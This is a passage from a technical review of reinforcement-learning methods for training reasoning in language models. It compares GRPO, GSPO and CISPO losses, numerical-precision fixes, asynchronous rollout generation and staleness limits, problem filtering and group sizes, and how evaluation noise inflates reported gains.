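Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, raise a deeper objection to GRPO. Importance ratios correct for stale data only when averaged over many samples, and GRPO has just one sample at each position in a response. Its token ratios therefore mostly add noise, which builds up over long responses. The Alibaba team argues that the reward belongs to the whole response, so the correction should too. GSPO uses the ratio

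s = (response's probability under the current model / its probability under the model that wrote it)^(1/length)

which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. It clips whole responses, with limits of only 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above.

For example, suppose a correct response has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 have a ratio of 1.5 and the rest have a ratio of 1. GRPO clips the 20 tokens and trains on the other 980. For GSPO, s is 1.5^(20/1000), or about 1.008, which is high enough that it clips all 1,000 tokens. In the team's runs, the share of tokens clipped was roughly 100 times larger with GSPO than with GRPO, yet GSPO reached higher scores with the same compute.

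The team also had a practical motive, which came from training mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, called experts. In a 48-layer model with 30 billion parameters, a single update changed about 10% of the experts chosen for the same rollout, which made token ratios change sharply. GRPO trained this model properly only when the software recorded the old choices and forced the model to repeat them. GSPO didn't need this. It may also work with the probabilities computed by the generating software, so the trainer could skip the forward pass that recomputes them. By the first section's arithmetic, this would save 2 of about 10 FLOP per parameter per token.

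The stated reason for GSPO's success may be wrong. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a mixture-of-experts model from the same family with and without the sequence-level ratio as a weight, keeping the clipping in both cases. The learning curves mostly overlapped. This makes sense because the ratio is averaged over thousands of tokens and is rarely far from 1, so multiplying by it changes little. The benefit seems to come from the clipping, which discards whole responses whose ratio falls outside the allowed range.

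Khatri and colleagues also had trouble with GSPO's stability, which is its main claimed advantage. Several of their runs collapsed partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model, but runs with Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, kept collapsing. The team looked for a bug and didn't find one.

### CISPO: capping the weight and keeping the token

CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, limits the influence of a token with a large ratio without discarding the token. With Aᵢ for the rollout's advantage and p for the token's probability under the current model, the two objectives are:

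| Rule | Quantity to maximise |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO-style | average over rollouts of (1/length) × sum over tokens of min(ρ · Aᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · Aᵢ) |
| CISPO | (1/total tokens) × sum over all tokens of fixed[min(ρ, ε_max)] · Aᵢ · log p |

Here "clip" limits ρ to the stated range, and "fixed" means the software treats the bracket as a constant when it computes the gradient.

The two formulas treat most tokens alike. The gradient of ρ is ρ · ∇log p, so a token within the limits contributes ρ · Aᵢ · ∇log p under either rule, apart from the averaging. The rules differ when a token reaches a limit. Under GRPO, the minimum switches to the clipped term, which does not depend on the model's parameters, so the gradient is zero. Under CISPO, log p is still in the formula, so the token keeps contributing with a capped weight. The table gives the number that multiplies Aᵢ · ∇log p,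 using DAPO's limits for the GRPO-style rule and a cap of 5 for CISPO.

| Advantage | Ratio ρ | GRPO-style weight | CISPO weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Positive | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Positive | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Negative | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Negative | 8 | 8 | 5 |

*DAPO* reports that the tokens GRPO clips at the upper limit are mostly improbable, with an average probability below 0.2. If an unusual step led to a correct answer, GRPO stops learning from it just as its probability starts to rise, while CISPO continues to learn from it. In the last row of the table, CISPO is more conservative than GRPO, because GRPO sets no upper limit on the weight of a token in a wrong answer.

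The tradeoff is that CISPO does not stop a token's probability from moving a long way on one batch. *DISPO* (2026), which proposes another loss, also points out that CISPO applies the same limits to correct and incorrect responses. In practice, CISPO has been easy to tune. Khatri and colleagues set its cap to 4, 5 and 8 and saw no significant difference, whereas changing the upper limit in DAPO's loss changed the performance ceiling.

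### Rounding errors

Token ratios should equal 1 before the first update on fresh rollouts, but they can differ from 1 because most developers generate rollouts with one program and update the model with another. The two programs give slightly different probabilities for the same parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the causes, including differences in attention implementation, batching and numerical precision.

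Rounding can have this effect because BF16, the 16-bit number format that many systems use, has only between two and three significant decimal digits. A model's output layer gives every possible token a score, and the token's probability depends on the exponential of that score. For scores between 16 and 32, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.125. Rounding can therefore move a score by up to 0.06 and a probability by about 6%, which is large compared with a clipping limit of 20%. With the 32-bit format FP32, the rounding error in the score is at most about 0.000001.

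MiniMax found that the mismatch was especially large at the output layer, and fixed it by computing that layer in FP32 in both programs. When Khatri and colleagues made the same change to their baseline, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61, the largest effect of any single change for which they give figures. Because the baseline's fitted curve can't exceed 0.52 with any amount of compute, the gain above that level can't be expressed as a compute multiplier.

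Another approach, truncated importance sampling, leaves the mismatch in place and corrects for it in the loss by multiplying each token's gradient by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities, capped at about 2. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), two independent BF16 runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model diverged despite this correction. FP16, another 16-bit format with finer rounding, gave stable training without it. One FP16 run with a length penalty also failed, but it succeeded when the researchers restarted it with identical settings, so a single failed run is weak evidence against a method.

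Researchers are still refining these corrections. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a fixed cap on the ratio truncates the wrong tokens, because the same numerical error produces a different ratio depending on how confident the model is. It caps the underlying error instead. In its tests, a fixed cap harmed training even though it truncated a similar share of tokens (4.3% against 3.8%), because it truncated low-confidence ones.

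### Testing the changes on one model

Most of these methods' inventors first reported results on their own models and data. To compare the methods fairly, Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They started from a baseline close to GRPO, with DAPO's clipping limits, and changed one component at a time. Each of these runs took about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and they extended the runs in which training remained stable. They then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed its components one by one. Finally, they trained with ScaleRL at larger scales.

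In the single-change tests, GSPO and CISPO both had much higher ceilings than DAPO's loss, and CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training. Of three ways to average the loss, giving each problem equal weight had the highest ceiling. ScaleRL consists entirely of existing components. It uses CISPO, FP32 in the output layer, equal weighting of problems in the loss, and normalisation over the whole batch, along with asynchronous generation and filters that remove uninformative problems.

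Khatri and colleagues also ran their own versions of four published recipes on the same model:

- **DeepSeek's GRPO** became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more responses ran into the length limit.
- **DAPO** needed a substitute for its resampling of uninformative problems, which would have slowed their system. They gave it a larger batch instead, and think this helped it if anything.
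- **Magistral**, from the French company Mistral, was similar to DAPO but generated rollouts asynchronously.
- **MiniMax's recipe** already had both CISPO and the FP32 fix. It trained stably, and its later scores matched the fitted curve.

ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, at 0.61, but it had an advantage because Khatri and colleagues had chosen its components on the same model and the same kind of problems. MiniMax's recipe is perhaps the most interesting of the four for understanding where gains come from, because by mid-2025 the company had already published both the loss function and the precision fix that did best in these tests.

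In their removal tests, Khatri and colleagues returned one component at a time to its baseline setting and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The curves they fitted to the first 8,000 hours predicted the rest well. None of the removals, even going back to DAPO's loss or to lower precision, changed the ceiling by more than their margin of error of 0.02.

The remaining differences were in efficiency. With a shared ceiling, the recipe's steepness B was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO's loss. If the two curves also had the same midpoint, DAPO's loss would need about 16% more compute to reach 90% of the total gain and about 22% more to reach 95%. A compute multiplier of roughly 1.2 is useful but would hardly change a forecast of AI progress. Part of the difference may also be noise, because B was 1.92 when Khatri and colleagues fitted ScaleRL with its own ceiling. Changing only the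 fitting method therefore moved B by more than a third of the gap between the two losses.

### Why a large gain can disappear in a better recipe

The precision fix raises the ceiling by 0.09 in one test and not at all in another because several of these changes repair the same damage. Rounding errors push token ratios away from 1. With DAPO's loss, some of those tokens cross the clipping limit and stop contributing. FP32 prevents the errors, and CISPO makes them less harmful because it keeps training on tokens with unusual ratios. A recipe with neither fix has a serious problem, and adding either one may solve most of it. Removing one from a recipe that has both then makes little difference. Khatri and colleagues give a similar explanation when they note that FP32 helps GRPO-style losses most.

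As a result, gains measured on a weak baseline can't simply be added up. If two fixes each raise the ceiling by 0.09 alone and by 0.09 together, adding their separate results gives twice the true gain. Removal tests err in the other direction. Removing either fix alone would leave the ceiling unchanged, so both would appear worthless. A full accounting would require testing every combination of fixes. ScaleRL has eight main components, which gives 256 possible recipes if each can be included or left out. At 16,000 GPU-hours each, testing them all would take about 4 million GPU-hours, ten times the compute used in the whole study.

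A gain can also look larger than it is when the baseline's training is unstable. The precision fix extended the baseline's stable training from about 3,500 GPU-hours to about 6,000, and CISPO extended it to about 7,000. A curve fitted to a run that is close to failing may level off because of instability, even if the model could still learn more. The baseline's plateau of 0.52 may therefore partly reflect instability, in which case the fix is better described as repairing training than as speeding up learning.

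A component that seems redundant on one model may still be needed on another. Removing FP32 from ScaleRL barely affected the 8-billion-parameter model but did hurt Scout. Khatri and colleagues give this as their main reason for keeping all the components, and their reasoning seems right for anyone planning a large and expensive run. Their removal tests could therefore understate the value of these changes for frontier models, which are much larger.

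### Why early leaders fall behind

Short comparisons favour methods that make fast early progress, including some that harm later results. Entropy collapse may be one cause of this harm. A model can improve quickly by concentrating on the solutions it already finds most often, but it then has too little variety left to discover others. DAPO widens the clipping range to try to prevent this. Entropy can't fully explain later performance, however. When Khatri and colleagues compared batches of 768 and 2,048 rollouts, entropy fell almost identically with each step, yet the larger batch gave much better results on outside benchmarks.

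Instability is easier to miss: GRPO would have looked stable in a 5,000-hour test but failed soon afterwards. Even differences between stable methods can take a long time to appear, as CISPO's advantage over GSPO did. Cheng and colleagues observe that performance typically levels off far later than most academic groups can afford to train, so the small studies behind most new losses usually can't show which would eventually perform best.

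### Simple recipes

If many components overlap, a recipe with few of them might do just as well. *JustRL* (2025) tested this on two models with 1.5 billion parameters, using a single stage of training and the same fixed settings for both. The models averaged 54.9% and 64.3% on nine mathematics benchmarks, which the paper describes as the best results for models of this kind, with half the compute of more elaborate methods. They improved steadily for more than 4,000 training steps, without the collapses and plateaus that usually lead developers to add schedules and extra stages. Perhaps some of the components in more elaborate methods fix problems that other components cause.

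Khatri and colleagues describe LitePPO, another minimalist recipe, as outperforming GRPO and DAPO on Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, though at smaller compute budgets than their own. Liu and colleagues reached 43.3% on the 2024 AIME by training a 7-billion-parameter model with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight A100 chips, or 216 GPU-hours. Their base model was already good at mathematics, so the result is stronger evidence of how little RL it needed than of the effect of the loss.

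PPO, which all these methods were meant to improve on, can also be competitive. In a small side experiment, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle for 250 steps and got a reward of 0.567 with PPO and 0.575 with GRPO. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) examined how many rollouts to generate per problem as compute grows, and found similar patterns with GRPO, PPO and CISPO.

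### Have researchers found the large fixes?

One reading is that GRPO had only a few big mistakes and that researchers have now corrected them. The simple recipes support this, as do the removal tests, in which most single changes to a good recipe no longer affect the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues conclude that all three families of loss (DAPO's, GSPO and CISPO) can be competitive when well tuned, and prefer CISPO mainly because it is stable and easy to tune.

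New losses have kept appearing in 2026, but many adjust the same few terms. *HISPO* (2026) calculates ratios for segments of a response, midway between GRPO's tokens and GSPO's whole responses. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) also changes the ratio. The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes how SAPO replaces the hard clipping limit with a smooth one. SAPO comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, which had introduced GSPO only months earlier.

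Automated search also suggests that it is much easier to make GRPO a lot worse than a lot better. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026), language-model agents proposed and tested variants of GRPO. Plain GRPO scored about 48 overall. One successful variant, which calculated the mean and standard deviation only from rollouts it counted as valid, scored 52.5. Several others scored more than 10 points below GRPO, and one scored 14.1.

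The other reading is that researchers have thoroughly searched a small family of methods. GRPO, DAPO, Dr. GRPO, GSPO and CISPO all sample a group of rollouts, give each a single score, compare it with the group's average and push all of the rollout's tokens in the same direction. They differ in how they weight and limit these updates. The small differences in the ablations are therefore no evidence against a much better method outside this family.

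*Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) changes how a rollout's reward is divided among its parts. Over five runs with matched budgets, the method's best accuracy averaged 61.7%, against 56.2% for GRPO, and its worst run beat GRPO's best. This comparison is better controlled than most, but each update used only 16 rollouts, against 768 in Khatri and colleagues' standard setup. Part of the advantage also came from stability, since GRPO lost 2.4 points between its best and final scores and the new method lost 0.3.

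*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that RL mostly changes a small number of choices among things the model can already do, and that a simple contrastive procedure can make the same changes without RL. The procedure took less than ten GPU-hours per model, and the resulting models matched or beat most of the RL-trained models in the comparison, which had used hundreds to tens of thousands of GPU-hours. If that held generally, the compute multiplier would be between 100 and 1,000, compared with roughly 1.2 for replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO inside ScaleRL.

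The comparison calls for caution because other groups trained the comparison models on different data, with recipes of varying quality, and none was trying to reach its score with as little compute as possible. A method that only selects among existing abilities may also stop improving early, which would give it a very large multiplier at low scores and none at higher ones. The natural test would be to apply the low-compute procedure to Khatri and colleagues' base model and see whether it comes close to 0.61.

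Published work also doesn't show how far the leading companies have progressed. *How to scale RL* (2025), a newsletter analysis from Interconnects, reports that employees at some of them had described GRPO as far behind their own methods. It suggests that this is true of the original GRPO, and that the companies' advantage is knowing which set of tricks works on their models and data. It also notes that the ScaleRL study used a single mathematics dataset, much of which an 8-billion-parameter model can learn to solve from worked examples alone. The choice of loss could matter more on harder problems, where correct rollouts are rare.

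I think the evidence favours the first reading for the family that grew out of GRPO, at least for mid-sized models trained on mathematics.

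## Producing and choosing rollouts more cheaply

A better loss function helps the model learn more from each rollout, but generating rollouts takes most of the time in a typical RL run. Developers can reduce that time by keeping their chips busy or by generating fewer rollouts for problems from which the model learns nothing.

### Why synchronous training leaves chips idle

Synchronous training finishes a whole batch of rollouts before updating the model, so most chips sit idle until the few longest rollouts finish.

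*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) measured how an H100 GPU's speed depends on the number of rollouts it generates at once, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Output in tokens per second rose almost linearly up to about 128 simultaneous rollouts and kept rising up to 256. The GPU therefore slows down as the short rollouts in a batch finish. Adding GPUs makes this worse, because each one has fewer rollouts to generate. A batch of 1,024 rollouts gives 128 to each of eight GPUs but only eight to each of 128 GPUs, and the batch still takes as long as its longest rollout.

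They split the speed of learning into two factors:

reward gained per hour = reward gained per rollout × rollouts processed per hour

The usual way to process more rollouts per hour is to generate enough for several updates at once. With 32 updates per batch, each of the 128 GPUs generates 256 rollouts instead of eight. Even 256 is too few to keep a GPU busy, because fewer remain in progress as the short ones finish. By the last update, the model is also training on rollouts from a version of itself 31 updates older. Beyond some point, the loss in reward per rollout cancels the gain in speed.

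### Updating the model in mid-rollout

Asynchronous training avoids the waiting by generating on some GPUs while others update the model. PipelineRL, the version that Khatri and colleagues adopted for ScaleRL, works as follows:

1. Each generating GPU always has the same number of rollouts in progress. When one finishes, the GPU puts it in a queue and starts on another problem.
2. As soon as the queue holds a full batch, the training GPUs take it and update the model.
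3. The training GPUs send the new parameters to the generating GPUs, which pause briefly to load them.
4. The generating GPUs carry on with their half-written rollouts, now using the new parameters.

A single rollout can therefore contain text from several versions of the model, starting with the oldest. Importance weights in the loss correct for the difference between these versions and the one being trained.

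To write each token, a model reuses stored intermediate results for all the earlier ones, known as the KV cache. An update to the model makes these results out of date, but PipelineRL keeps them to save time. Piché and colleagues tested this with up to 32 updates during a rollout. The mixed rollouts stayed much closer to what the newest model would have written than rollouts from a single old version did, and recomputing the cache helped only slightly. The test rollouts had at most 2,048 tokens, so the test is weaker evidence about rollouts of 30,000 tokens.

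On 128 H100 GPUs, PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as conventional training with 32 updates per batch, the most that conventional training could use without diverging (it diverged with 64). Reward per rollout was the same as in conventional training with 8 or 16 updates per batch, so the speed-up came from processing about twice as many rollouts per hour. PipelineRL therefore needed roughly half the GPU-hours, but just as many samples and nearly as many FLOP. The factor of two is partly an estimate, because Piché and colleagues simulated the conventional method with their own software and calculated how fast an efficient version would have run.

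The speed-up also depends on the size of the cluster. Piché and colleagues expect a smaller advantage on a small cluster, where every GPU has plenty of text to generate anyway, and on a very large one, where the time to generate a single rollout limits the overall speed.

Khatri and colleagues found that PipelineRL had a much steeper curve (a higher B) than conventional training and a similar ceiling. Removing it from the finished ScaleRL recipe also left the ceiling within their 0.02 margin of error. In their appendix, they nevertheless describe this choice as one of the few that shift the ceiling, and they attribute the shift to fresher rollouts. The fitted values hardly support that claim. Since reward per rollout didn't improve in the original PipelineRL tests, less waiting is probably the main cause of the gain.

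### How stale can a rollout be?

Khatri and colleagues added a limit to PipelineRL that makes the training GPUs wait if they get k updates ahead of the GPUs generating rollouts. A higher k means less waiting but older rollouts. The best values they found were 4 and 8, which did equally well.

Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, seem to contradict this. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with several limits and found that, over the first 400 updates, higher limits slowed learning, with the slowest learning at 8. But they measured progress per update, while Khatri and colleagues measured it per GPU-hour, and a run with a limit of 8 can learn less from each update yet more per GPU-hour.

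Beyond some limit, training collapses rather than just slowing down. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trace this to the importance weights. Each rollout's weight is the product of its token ratios, so tiny differences compound and a few rollouts can dominate an update. If the current model is 0.5% more likely than the old one to write each of 1,000 tokens, the rollout's weight is 1.005^1000, or about 147. If it is 0.5% less likely, the weight is about 0.007.

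The effective sample size measures how many rollouts really count:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Sixteen rollouts with equal weights have an effective sample size of 16. If one has a weight of 8 and the other fifteen have weights of 0.5, the effective sample size is 15.5² / 67.75, or about 3.5. Huang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on rollouts 10 updates old. The effective sample size fell first, then the model moved abruptly away from the version generating the rollouts, and its reward collapsed. This happened even though they had capped the weights at 8, which delayed collapse longer than any other cap or filter they tried.

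Their remedy starts from the learning rate used with fresh rollouts and lowers it in proportion to the square root of the effective sample size. In the example, a fall from 16 to 3.5 would roughly halve the learning rate. They also replace the baseline, normally the group's average reward, with a weighted average that reduces noise in the update. With both changes, training stayed stable even with rollouts 128 updates old.

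But their measured speed-up comes from a much shorter lag. On a task in which the model uses tools over many turns, with rollouts two updates old, the new method matched the best accuracy of synchronous training in about 42 hours instead of 105. Simply capping the weights made training collapse on this task, even at that lag. The result at 128 updates shows that training can use such old rollouts without collapsing, but it doesn't show that using them saves anything.

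A limit counted in updates can't be universal anyway, because the learning rate determines how far the model moves in each update. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They used plain GRPO without any extra correction for staleness, and sent new parameters to the generating GPUs every 8, 16 or 32 updates. Both models gave the same results:

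| Learning rate | Every 8 updates | Every 16 updates | Every 32 updates | Updates before collapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 × 10⁻⁷ | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | collapsed | collapsed | 160 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | stable | collapsed | 320 |

Training was stable when the product of the interval and the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. A developer who doubles the interval therefore has to roughly halve the learning rate, which loses some of the time saved.

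When a run did collapse, the time it took depended only on the learning rate. A lower rate can therefore delay a collapse without preventing it, and a run near the boundary can look stable for hundreds of updates. The times agree exactly across columns partly because they were measured coarsely. With an interval of 32, the recorded time could only be a multiple of 32. Most settings also had only one run. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the same pattern at an interval of 16 but took twice as long to collapse.

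ScaleRL would fail this test, since its lag limit of 8 and learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ give a product of 4 × 10⁻⁶, yet it trained stably for thousands of updates. The comparison isn't exact, because ScaleRL sends out new parameters after every update and 8 is only the maximum lag. Its loss also caps the importance weights. The boundary Song and colleagues found seems specific to plain GRPO on their setup, and a better recipe can probably go well past it.

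### Discarding surplus rollouts

Rollouts also age after they are finished. If the generating GPUs produce rollouts faster than the training GPUs can use them, completed rollouts pile up in the queue, and every update makes them one update older. This backlog doesn't speed up training, because the training GPUs are already busy.

Li and colleagues propose discarding surplus rollouts. If the queue holds 1,000 rollouts and the target is 800, the target rejection rate is 20%. Choosing by age alone would remove too many long rollouts, which often come from harder problems, because the model is updated more times while they are being written. The software therefore counts a rollout's queue time in full but discounts its writing time if the model still assigns similar probabilities to the text.

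In tests on mathematics, this method matched synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time, a speed-up of about 1.9 times. At equal running time, its average accuracy was 18.7% higher than that of asynchronous training without the filter. The comparison covers only the first 300 updates, so it is weak evidence of the highest accuracy the method can reach. The saving is in GPU-hours, not necessarily in FLOP, since the method deliberately discards some of the rollouts it generates.

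The 2x, 2.5x and 1.9x speed-ups in these three studies can't be multiplied, because each comes mainly from reclaiming the same idle time. Faster generation is still possible after that time is reclaimed, since Piché and colleagues put typical arithmetic use during generation at only about 10% of a GPU's theoretical maximum.

### Choosing which problems to attempt

Busy chips can still spend their time on groups whose rollouts all get the same reward and so teach the model nothing. For G independent attempts with success rate p, the chance of such a group is

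p^G + (1 − p)^G

where the first term is the chance that all attempts succeed and the second the chance that all fail. For groups of 16:

| Success rate | Groups with no signal | Average rollouts needed for one useful group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 85% | 108 |
| 0.5 | 0.003% | 16 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 20 |

The simplest response is to drop these groups before the update. Khatri and colleagues found that this raised the ceiling of their baseline, which had included the groups in the average and so diluted the contribution of the others. Dropping a group can't save the arithmetic used to generate it, but it can save the arithmetic of training on it, which is three times as much by the 2-and-6 rule.

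DAPO goes further and samples new problems until useful groups fill the batch. This keeps the batch size constant, but the last column of the table shows how much computation it can take for hard problems. It also works poorly on some systems. In the conventional setup that Khatri and colleagues used for DAPO, each generating GPU had to fill a fixed share of the batch, so one that drew many useless problems would have left the others idle.

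A developer can also save the compute used for generation by not attempting such problems. ScaleRL records the model's success rate on each training problem and permanently retires any problem that reaches 90%. This also raised the baseline's performance ceiling. Unlike PipelineRL, retiring problems can save samples, FLOP and GPU-hours at once.

The 90% threshold removes problems the model could still learn from. At a success rate of 0.9, 81% of groups provide a training signal, although with ScaleRL's normalisation it has only about a third of the weight of the signal from an evenly split problem. Problems with a true success rate below the threshold can also be removed by chance. If the decision rested on a single group of 16, a problem with a true success rate of 80% would reach the 15 successes needed for removal about 14% of the time.

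The rule assumes that an easy problem stays easy, but *IsoCompute Playbook* gives some reason to doubt this. Its models trained on problems that the base model had solved 30% to 60% of the time, yet ended up almost never solving some of them, apparently because updates for other problems interfered. The software would never detect this in a retired problem. However, the study also found that adding very easy problems to a mixture of easy and hard ones didn't help and sometimes hurt. Training on hard problems alone made the model much worse at easier ones, so a filter shouldn't leave only the hardest.

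### More rollouts per problem or more updates?

Even with well-chosen problems, a developer has to decide how many times to attempt each one. *IsoCompute Playbook* treats the budget as a product:

total rollouts = problems per batch × rollouts per problem × number of updates

With 32 problems per batch, a budget of about a million rollouts allows 4,096 updates at eight rollouts per problem, but only 64 updates at 512. The study compared such choices on three base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using about 120,000 GPU-hours of training.

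The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. With few rollouts per problem, the model improved quickly because it was updated many times, but progress stalled early. Using more rollouts per problem makes each update less noisy and spreads progress more evenly over the problems. At equal compute, training with 128 rollouts per problem left fewer problems unsolved than training with 8. On problems of medium difficulty for the base model, the best number levelled off at about 512, and 2,048 brought no further gain.

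The best number of rollouts per problem levelled off earlier on hard problems, which the base model solved at most 6% of the time. The formula above helps explain why. At a success rate of one in a thousand, a group of 16 is useful 1.6% of the time and a group of 512 about 40% of the time, so a useful group takes roughly 1,000 rollouts at size 16 and 1,300 at size 512. Larger groups don't reduce the number of rollouts needed to find a success, and they leave less of the budget for updates.

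The best group size also depends on what the developer wants. On hard problems, larger groups did more to raise the share of problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts, while smaller groups did more to raise the share it solved in all four. On easier problems, the reverse was true.

Khatri and colleagues found much less effect from the number of rollouts per problem. They kept the batch at 768 rollouts and tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 per problem. The fitted ceilings ranged from 0.585 to 0.61, a spread only slightly larger than their margin of error. The two results are compatible, because Khatri and colleagues covered a much narrower range. They also reduced the number of problems as they added rollouts, whereas the main IsoCompute comparison kept 32 problems per batch, so its larger groups also meant larger batches, which may explain part of the benefit. When IsoCompute held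 the batch size fixed, larger groups still did better in long runs on the easier problems, but there was no consistent pattern on the hard problems.

The number of different problems per batch seems to matter less than the number of rollouts per problem. On the easier IsoCompute problems, changing the number of problems moved the final score by 1.9%, while changing the number of rollouts moved it by 9.2%. On the hard problems, the figures were closer, at 2.2% and 3.1%. The study recommends using the smallest number of problems per batch that keeps training stable.

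IsoCompute measures compute in rollouts and reports similar conclusions when measuring it in tokens. Large groups would probably look even better if compute were measured in GPU-hours, because they let each GPU generate more text at once.

### Larger batches and longer rollouts

Batch size involves the same tradeoff between early and late progress. In ScaleRL, batches of 512, 768 and 2,048 rollouts had fitted ceilings of 0.605, 0.61 and 0.645, but the largest batch approached its ceiling much more slowly. According to the fitted curves, the run with 768 rollouts had made 79% of its total gain after 5,000 GPU-hours, while the run with 2,048 had made only 21%. This agrees with the IsoCompute finding that the best total batch size grows with the budget.

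Raising the length limit to about 32,000 tokens changed the fitted curve in almost the same way as the larger batch did. Longer limits may help partly because they cut off fewer rollouts. Khatri and colleagues found that training with batches of 768 usually became unstable once 10% to 15% of rollouts hit the limit. With the longer limit, this share rose briefly to about 4%, then fell below 2%.

Interrupting the model controls length with less compute. At a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, ScaleRL inserts an instruction to stop thinking and give an answer. Replacing these interruptions with a reward penalty for long answers did not improve the results.

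Larger batches and longer rollouts make results worse at a small compute budget, so they are better described as ways of using a large budget than as efficiency gains.

### A larger model, more updates or a better grader?

Wilhelm and Kao also include model size and the compute used for grading in the budget. With the same number of FLOPs, a 7-billion-parameter model gets fewer rollouts and updates than a 3-billion-parameter one, and a neural grader leaves less compute for both. They found no division of compute between rollouts and updates that was best for every model, grader and measure of success. Accuracy on mathematics problems was usually highest in the runs that used the largest share of compute for updates, while a separate model that judged the quality of the reasoning often gave higher ratings to runs with a more moderate share.

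Wilhelm and Kao's evidence is weaker than that of the other two studies. The best runs with five reward systems scored between 69.8% and 71.4% on 500 problems, where the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the differences are too small to tell which reward system is better. Wilhelm and Kao also tried to predict good divisions from small pilot runs. They correctly predicted whether a setup needed a high or a lower share of updates, but the predicted settings didn't beat the existing baseline in new runs.

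| | *IsoCompute Playbook* | Khatri and colleagues | Wilhelm and Kao |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit of compute | rollouts | GPU-hours | FLOP |
| Rollouts per problem | 8 to 2,048 | 8 to 32 | 2 |
| Models | 4 to 8 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters, and Scout | 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, training only small added adapters |
| What they varied | rollouts, problems and updates | batch size, rollout length and rollouts per problem | model size, rollouts, updates and grading |

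When each problem gets only two rollouts and the reward is either right or wrong, at least half of all groups carry no signal, whatever the success rate. The best share of updates that Wilhelm and Kao found may therefore not apply to groups of 16 or more. Where the studies overlap, they agree that the best division of compute depends on the setup. IsoCompute and ScaleRL also both find that settings that perform best on a small budget can perform worse than others on a large one.

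## Why many reported improvements shrink when retested

The researchers who invented the methods reported most of the gains in the last two sections, often after testing on only one or two small models. When other researchers repeat such tests with the same evaluation for every model, many of the gains shrink and some disappear. An inflated gain in score also inflates any compute multiplier calculated from it.

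### How a method gets credit for a gain it didn't cause

The simplest cause is that the new method was compared with a weak version of the old one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models* that their method, DASH, cut training time by 83% compared with a standard implementation of GRPO. DASH generates rollouts in one large batch, updates the model in smaller pieces, and skips rollouts with advantages close to zero. A developer who already keeps the chips that generate rollouts busy and drops uninformative groups would probably gain much less, because those measures remove much of the same waste.

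Researchers can also score the base model too low. If the checker looks for the answer in a box and the model writes it in plain text, the checker marks a correct answer wrong. A little RL teaches the model to use the box, and its score jumps even though its mathematics is no better. A different prompt might have done the same without any training. A starting score R0 that is too low also distorts the fitted curves from the second section, because the early format fix counts as part of the gain and the run seems to reach its midpoint with less compute than it needs.

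Contamination is another problem. Many test problems are on the internet along with their solutions, so they may be in a model's pre-training data. RL can then raise the score by making the model more likely to reproduce answers from that data.

### Noise on a 30-question test

The AIME has 30 questions. If a model answers half of them correctly, a single run has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091

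or about 9 percentage points. The difference between two such runs has a standard error of about 13 points, so a 10-point gain could easily be luck. With the 500 questions of MATH500, the two figures are about 2 and 3 points.

The formula combines luck in which questions are on the test with luck in how the model answers them on a particular run. Repeating the test averages out only the second kind. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured that second kind in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* by running a 1.5-billion-parameter model ten times on the 2024 AIME. The scores averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, while the formula gives 8.3. A smaller figure is expected because a model solves some questions nearly every time and others almost never. The average of ten runs has a run-to-run standard error of only 1.5 points, but it is still a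 poor guide to how the model would do on 30 different questions.

Choosing the best checkpoint turns this noise into an apparent gain. Suppose a training run teaches the model nothing, and a researcher tests 20 of its checkpoints once each, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points per score. On average, the best score will be about 9 points above the model's true level. Reporting the chosen checkpoint's score on a different test avoids this bias. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose checkpoints by their average on six mathematics benchmarks and then reported their scores on ARC, a non-mathematical test. The selection would still bias the mathematics scores of the same checkpoints upwards.

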